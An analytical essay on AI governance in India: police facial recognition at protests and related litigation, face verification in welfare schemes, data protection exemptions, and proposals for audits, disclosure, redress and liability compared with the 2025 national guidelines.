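The government says it needs facial recognition because India has too few police, and that the technology will help prevent crime and find missing children. There is some evidence that it helps police deal with crime. Delhi Police credit their system with helping to solve 16 cases in one police station's area and 13 in another, according to The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project*. The figures would be more persuasive if police also published how many people they had investigated by mistake, and how many of the cases they could have solved without the software.

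The argument about missing children has a basis in a January 2018 order, in which the Delhi High Court directed police to use facial recognition to trace them. Marda reports that the system's accuracy was below 1% in August 2019 and that it sometimes confused boys with girls. The technology has improved since, so these results are weak evidence of what a current system could do. Whatever the system's accuracy, the order's purpose was to find children, so searching a protest for people with criminal records needs a separate justification.

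Police also say they target only criminals. In the Supreme Court they denied keeping profiles of everyone at Jantar Mantar, and that may be true. But to find people on the list, the software has to scan and compare every visible face, including those of people with no record. Deleting the other faces afterwards reduces the intrusion but doesn't remove it.

Police have also expanded the list before. According to The Free Press Journal's *Delhi Police uses facial recognition software to identify 'habitual protesters'*, police said in 2019 that they had added "law and order suspects" picked out from archived video. An Indian Express investigation that year found a set of images of "rabble-rousers and miscreants" compiled from protest footage. Police now say the database covers only people accused of serious offences. The 1,884 matches in the residual category don't disprove this, since some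 of those offences may be serious, but nobody outside the police can check the claim.

The Wire and the Pulitzer Center's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* (2025) found cases in which police arrested people solely on the basis of a facial recognition match.

The scale of facial recognition is a good reason to ask Parliament for a specific law. A police officer can't remember 300,000 faces, and she doesn't create a searchable record of everyone she sees. The authorities' best argument is perhaps that police already have similar powers, since an officer may stand at a gate and recognise a wanted man without a special statute. Hyderabad's police commissioner, C.V. Anand, made a related point in 2022 when he said his force was "not barging into anybody's house to take pictures". However, the Supreme Court recognised in *Puttaswamy* that privacy extends to public places,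 and it reaffirmed *Malak Singh*, an older ruling under which police surveillance must not be arbitrary, reach people outside legally recognised categories or suppress basic freedoms.

### Checking identity for pensions, rations and travel

Other public bodies mostly use facial recognition for verification. The central government's pensions department has an app that checks a pensioner's face to confirm she is still alive. Telangana invited bids for 17,500 ration-shop devices that could include face recognition, and its election commission tried the technology at ten polling stations. In these cases the harm comes from missed matches, because the state may then refuse a pensioner her pension or a voter her ballot.

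Kakkar and Singh's call for consultation concerns identification in public places, so it does not obviously cover these uses. But they also say that any government deployment of AI must meet the *Puttaswamy* conditions, so a pension office would have to explain why a paper certificate or a visit would not work as well. For someone who can barely walk, a face check at home may well be less intrusive, as long as she can still use another method if it fails.

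Some civilian bodies use facial recognition to identify strangers. South Western Railway plans to install 2,784 cameras at 228 stations. Its first installation, in the Mysuru division, alerts staff when a face matches one in a criminal database. Kakkar and Singh's conditions apply to the railway as well as to the police.

### Court cases and the data protection law

S.Q. Masood, the activist who challenged Telangana's ration-card cancellations, also brought what Reuters called India's first case against facial recognition. Police in Hyderabad had stopped him during a Covid lockdown, told him to take off his mask and photographed him without giving a reason. He sued in December 2021, arguing that the state's use of the technology was unnecessary and disproportionate and lacked safeguards. The case does not appear to have led to a judgment. Telangana's police can search 980,000 photographs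 in about 15 seconds, according to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026).

Former student leader Aishe Ghosh has petitioned the Delhi High Court against the filming of protesters at Jantar Mantar. She alleges that from 20 June 2026 police recorded people continuously, even while they ate and rested, and threatened to send the pictures to their parents and colleges. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, representing the police, said they routinely record protests there and called her petition "luxury litigation". The judges asked whether any standard procedure governs policing at protest sites. Ghosh could win without a ruling on facial recognition because her complaint is mainly about filming.

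In a Supreme Court petition, *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (2026), A.A. Rahim, a member of Parliament's upper house, challenges the use of facial recognition on peaceful protesters. He wants the Court to declare indiscriminate biometric surveillance at peaceful assemblies unconstitutional and to halt it until Parliament passes a law, according to The Hitavada's *SC agrees to hear plea against Police's use of 'facial recognition'* (2026). The Court agreed on 13 August to hear him along with earlier petitioners.

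On 1 September the Court quashed all the police cases arising from the student protests but let the government proceed against the 2,873 people (Outlook India, *Jantar Mantar Protest*, 2026). Police had said they would examine only those with records of serious offences (Madhyamam, *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch 'criminals'*). The order allowed the state to act on the matches while the lawfulness of the scanning was still in dispute. By October Delhi Police were planning riot vans equipped with AI and a network of facial recognition cameras (McConvey, *Delhi police riot vans, facial recognition cameras raise surveillance questions*, 2026).

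India's data protection law offers people little protection from facial recognition by public bodies. Section 17(2)(a) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets the central government exempt any state body from nearly the whole Act, on grounds such as state security or public order. Another clause of Section 17 lifts most duties from anyone who processes data to prevent, detect or investigate an offence, so police may not need a special exemption. In its paper on facial recognition, NITI Aayog had recommended against exempting law enforcement agencies from the data protection law.

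These exemptions free the police from duties under one statute but do not authorise them to scan a crowd, so they do not meet the requirement in *Puttaswamy* for an enabling law. An ordinary act of Parliament also cannot set aside a fundamental right. A person whom the system wrongly flags can therefore still go to court, although she may never learn that she was flagged.

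## Assessment before use, audits and redress

Courts usually act only after harm has occurred. In their 2020 comments, Kakkar and Singh propose checks before a system is used, while it runs, and after it has harmed someone. They took most of these tools from work done abroad and offered them as models to consider rather than as draft legislation.

Suppose a state wants software to screen applications for a widows' pension. A widow qualifies if her household earns less than a set amount, and the software estimates the household's income from land, vehicle and electricity records.

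### Before use

For sensitive contexts, Kakkar and Singh want systems assessed for safety, compliance with the law and likely effect on society. For the most sensitive sectors, they suggest following India's rules for medical devices, which under a 2020 amendment require every device to be registered with a central licensing authority before it is sold. A similar rule would keep the state from using the pension software until a regulator had registered it. They don't say which sectors would need this or which body would do it.

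They also suggest an equality checklist, adapted from one by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies. The organisation using it first checks whether the system treats people differently because of a protected trait, directly or through a proxy. It then checks whether the algorithm or its training data puts a protected group at a disadvantage. If so, this is apparent indirect discrimination, and the organisation must identify a legitimate aim that could justify it. In the pension example, widows from one caste might live with relatives more often than other widows do. If the software counts the relatives' income, the department would have to explain why. An Indian checklist would need to cover caste explicitly, and someone would still have to decide how large a disadvantage must be to count.

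The most detailed proposal is a five-stage audit after the design is finished and before the system goes into use.

| Stage | What auditors do | Invented pension system |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarify the purpose, assess social impact, review the ethics and study similar systems | They see that a widow could lose her pension because of her brother's income |
| Mapping | Identify the people involved and record who is responsible for what | The list includes the welfare department, its contractor and the land records office |
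| Collecting documents | Gather checklists and datasheets on the model's development, assumptions and intended use | They find no record of tests in villages without electricity meters |
| Testing | Imitate a hostile user, try extreme cases, and rate how likely and how severe each failure is | The software rejects 70 of 2,000 past applicants whom officers had found eligible |
| Reflection | Plan how to reduce the risks | An officer will visit every applicant who lives with relatives |

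The software accepted 96.5% of the eligible widows in the test, but its error rate could still be much higher for one group than for another. If 1,700 of the widows lived independently and 300 lived with relatives, and the software rejected 34 of the first group and 36 of the second, the error rates would be 2% and 12%. The auditors would find this difference only if they had learned at the scoping stage which groups to compare.

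Kakkar and Singh describe internal audits, external audits and audits by a regulator. Riskier systems would face stricter requirements, and the level of risk would also determine who completes the equality checklist. They leave it to regulators to define the categories. Because they set a higher threshold for the state, a benefits system would presumably need more than an internal audit.

### An audit made for companies

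Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed the five stages in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) for organisations that want to check their own systems before release. In their process, auditors work alongside the developers throughout the project and judge the system against the organisation's own values or principles. Kakkar and Singh move the audit to the end of the design work, when it is late to ask whether the state should build the system at all.

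A regulator who used this audit would have to replace the company's values with legal standards. That fits Kakkar and Singh's constitutional approach, although they don't rewrite the five stages to make this change. As an outsider, the regulator would also need a legal power to demand missing documents that an employee could get by asking a colleague. Kakkar and Singh partly provide for this by calling for rules on how long developers keep their records and which authorities may inspect them.

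The reflection stage transfers less easily to a regulator. A company's auditors can help the developers plan repairs, but a regulator who does the same may later have to judge her own advice. It would be safer for her to identify the faults, leave the developer to fix them and refuse approval until the fixes work.

The term "external" also covers auditors with different incentives. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, distinguishes audits by a company's own team, by a contractor it pays and by an outsider with no such tie. A paid contractor may hope for repeat business. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) warn in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that audits remain poorly defined, so a claim to have passed one is hard to verify and may even make harm worse. For instance, a welfare department might stop checking rejections because its supplier holds a certificate. Publishing the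 audit's method and its results for each group would reduce this risk, but Kakkar and Singh don't require it.

### While the system runs

No test before release covers everything, so Kakkar and Singh want developers to keep monitoring a system and correct errors promptly. They also want a mix of the developers, outside experts and regulators to reassess the system periodically, because some systems keep learning while in use.

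In the pension example, the electricity company might start billing several households through one shared meter. The software would then overestimate their incomes, and rejections in that district might rise from 9% to 15%. The rise is a warning, but it doesn't show which rejections are wrong. The department would have to visit a random sample of rejected widows to find out, since many will never complain.

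Kakkar and Singh also recommend model cards, which Google had proposed. A model card is a short document that describes what a trained model is for, how it performed in tests under different conditions and for different groups, and where people should not use it. The card for the pension software would give the 12% error rate for widows living with relatives. An official in another state could then see that the software would be a poor choice for a district where most widows live with relatives. Regulations would require deployers to disclose a system's purpose, expected accuracy and limits, and to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

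Different people need different explanations, and Kakkar and Singh adopt five audiences from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers:

- **Users** need a non-technical account of what the system does and why.
- **Validators**, who certify systems, need its processes, input data and design choices.
- **Incident investigators** need enough information to trace a failure, and must follow standards of openness in their own reports.
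- **Lawyers and judges** need evidence they can follow whatever their technical knowledge.
- **The public** needs enough to have confidence in the technology.

This list doesn't fit benefits well. An official uses the pension software, and the widow may never see it. She needs to know which record counted against her and what income the software assigned to her, so an Indian rule should probably name people in her position as a separate audience.

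Kakkar and Singh would also give people a right to object to decisions made solely by automated means, as European data protection law does. The 2019 bill then before Parliament did not include this right, and neither does the data protection act that Parliament passed in 2023.

### Complaints and investigations

For redress, Kakkar and Singh borrow two ideas from a 2019 report by Atomium, a European institute. The first is an AI ombudsperson, who would examine uses of AI that users or the public report as unfair. The second is a guided complaint process as simple as a right-to-information request. Under India's Right to Information Act of 2005, a citizen writes to a public office and pays a small fee, without having to give a reason. The office normally has 30 days to answer, and an official who delays without good cause can face a personal fine.

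An information request is a good model for a widow without a lawyer, but it produces only information, and a complaint about a pension must also be able to change the decision. Kakkar and Singh want redress to cover the harm and the costs, which in her case would mean restoring the pension and paying the missed months. If 300 widows complained about the same shared meters, an ombudsperson could ask the department to reopen every similar case, including those of women who had not complained. Kakkar and Singh do not say whether the department would have to comply.

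Kakkar and Singh would model investigations of serious AI failures on the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. When a foreign aircraft has a serious accident, the country where it happened opens an inquiry to prevent another accident, without assigning blame. Countries could share reports on AI failures in the same way. Kakkar and Singh first propose this for significant breaches of privacy or security, which would exclude wrongful pension rejections, even on a large scale. Later they describe investigators examining any "harmful outcome", and this wider scope is more useful for public benefits.

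People may speak more freely to an investigator who isn't looking for someone to punish. But such an inquiry won't establish who owes a victim money, so she needs another way to prove her claim.

### Proving fault

Under Indian product liability law, an injured consumer generally has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. An engineer can examine a car's failed brakes, but if a self-driving car fails to recognise a pedestrian, the cause may lie in the training data, the design or something the system learned later, and the company holds most of the evidence. Several firms may have contributed to the failure, and each could plausibly blame another.

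This difficulty is why Kakkar and Singh want India to study a possible change to the burden of proof, although they don't propose a particular rule. One moderate option would be for courts to presume a defect when a company withholds relevant records, as the European Union's 2024 product liability directive does. A company with good audit documents could still defend itself, so the rule would also reward careful record-keeping.

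The widow has no consumer claim, so an equivalent rule for her would require the department to prove its software's finding once she disputes it. This seems fair, because the department can look up the land record or meter reading far more easily than she can prove that she has no hidden income.

### The national guidelines of 2025

The government chose a lighter approach. On 5 November 2025, the IT ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written by a committee chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras. The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage.

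| Measure | Kakkar and Singh, 2020 | Ravindran's committee, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Possible registration in particularly sensitive sectors | No mandatory approvals or licences unless a regulator finds them necessary |
| Audits | Stricter as risk rises, some by regulators | Voluntary, by the organisation or a third party |
| Disclosure | Required by regulation | Transparency reports, which go confidentially to regulators if they contain sensitive information |
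| Incidents | Investigation modelled on aviation | National database that people can report to without fear of penalties |
| Liability | Possible change to the burden of proof | Responsibility graded by function, risk and care taken |

The committee is unclear about whether organisations using AI must set up complaint channels. In its discussion, it "recommends" them, in several languages and with reasonable deadlines, but the matching item in its list of recommendations begins with "Mandate". Either way, each organisation would hear complaints about itself. The committee expects sector regulators to handle grievances in their own fields, but a state welfare department has no regulator comparable to the central bank, and the committee does not propose an ombudsperson.

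Existing laws remain binding, and the committee relies on those covering information technology, data protection, consumer protection and crime. It also cites rules that require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days. For discrimination by recruitment software, it lists laws on disability, transgender rights, caste atrocities and wages. The Code on Wages of 2019 bars sex discrimination in recruitment, so it could help women whom consumer law does not cover.

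The case for light regulation is somewhat persuasive. The committee argues that many harms are already illegal and that heavy rules could slow a young industry. India has little systematic evidence of AI harm, so early rules might aim at the wrong problems. Voluntary measures can supply that evidence, and regulators can later make the useful ones compulsory. At the launch, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, presented "Do No Harm" as the core principle and stressed controlled trials, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025).

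The weak point is where the evidence would come from, since an organisation with bad results has the least reason to publish them. In Telangana, journalists took a year to document the wrongful ration decisions. The committee's incentives also suit companies better than the state. It suggests directing venture capital to responsible firms and letting competitors report violations, but a welfare department has no investors or competitors. The committee recommends training officials to buy and manage AI, but its main difference from Kakkar and Singh is that it sets no higher threshold for government use.

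In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) calls for a risk-based law that holds the state to the same standard as business. Kakkar and Singh ask for more, although an equal and binding standard would already go well beyond the guidelines.

### The turn towards a law

The government has since moved closer to its critics. In July 2026 the IT ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, said AI platforms needed safeguards but that regulation should not stifle innovation (IANS, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within 30 days and said industry would play a key role in regulation (Business Standard, *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*, 2026). Two weeks later he said AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation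 on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). By 6 December the paper was late, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026).

Individual agencies have moved faster. The telecom regulator published draft guidelines on responsible AI in telecommunications on 30 October (Rai, *TRAI & AI*, 2026). CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, issued guidelines for AI security audits with four levels of risk. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) noted that the guidelines do not state their legal basis, their start date or any penalty for ignoring them. The risk levels resemble Kakkar and Singh's graded audits, but a system that is secure against hackers can still wrongly reject widows.

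### Cost, secrecy and the limits of explanation

Audits are a heavier financial burden for small firms than for large ones. Kakkar and Singh propose scaling the duties to the risk, an approach the European Commission also favoured to spare smaller firms. A shop's chatbot would have few duties. CERT-In does not relax its standards for small firms when it rates a system high-risk or critical. That is reasonable for the pension software, since a wrongful rejection hurts a widow just as much when the supplier is small. The state could include the cost of the audit in the contract.

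Companies also worry about trade secrets. The AI Stack paper favoured publishing source code, while NITI Aayog preferred to explain how systems reach decisions. Kakkar and Singh would let authorised bodies inspect a developer's records, with safeguards for confidential information. Much of the work can be done without the code. For example, an auditor can run past applications through the pension software and count the errors. The widow needs even less information. The meter reading and the income estimate concern her own household, so no supplier has a good claim to keep them secret.

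Self-assessment is harder to defend, and Kakkar and Singh accept it only alongside the involvement of outside experts and regulators. This requires regulators to have enough skilled staff, which Kakkar and Singh recognise many lack. Ravindran's committee also lists limited regulatory capacity among its reasons for coordinating the work across government.

Developers themselves may not know how a system reached a result, and Kakkar and Singh accept that a completely transparent AI system may be impossible. This is their largest concession, and it leads them to put more weight on continuous checks and to let regulators add transparency requirements as problems appear. For welfare benefits, though, they may concede too much. The law already defines who qualifies for a pension, usually by a few facts such as age, income and marital status. A department can have software gather those facts and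 apply the legal rule openly. If it chooses an opaque model instead, it should have to show what the model adds.
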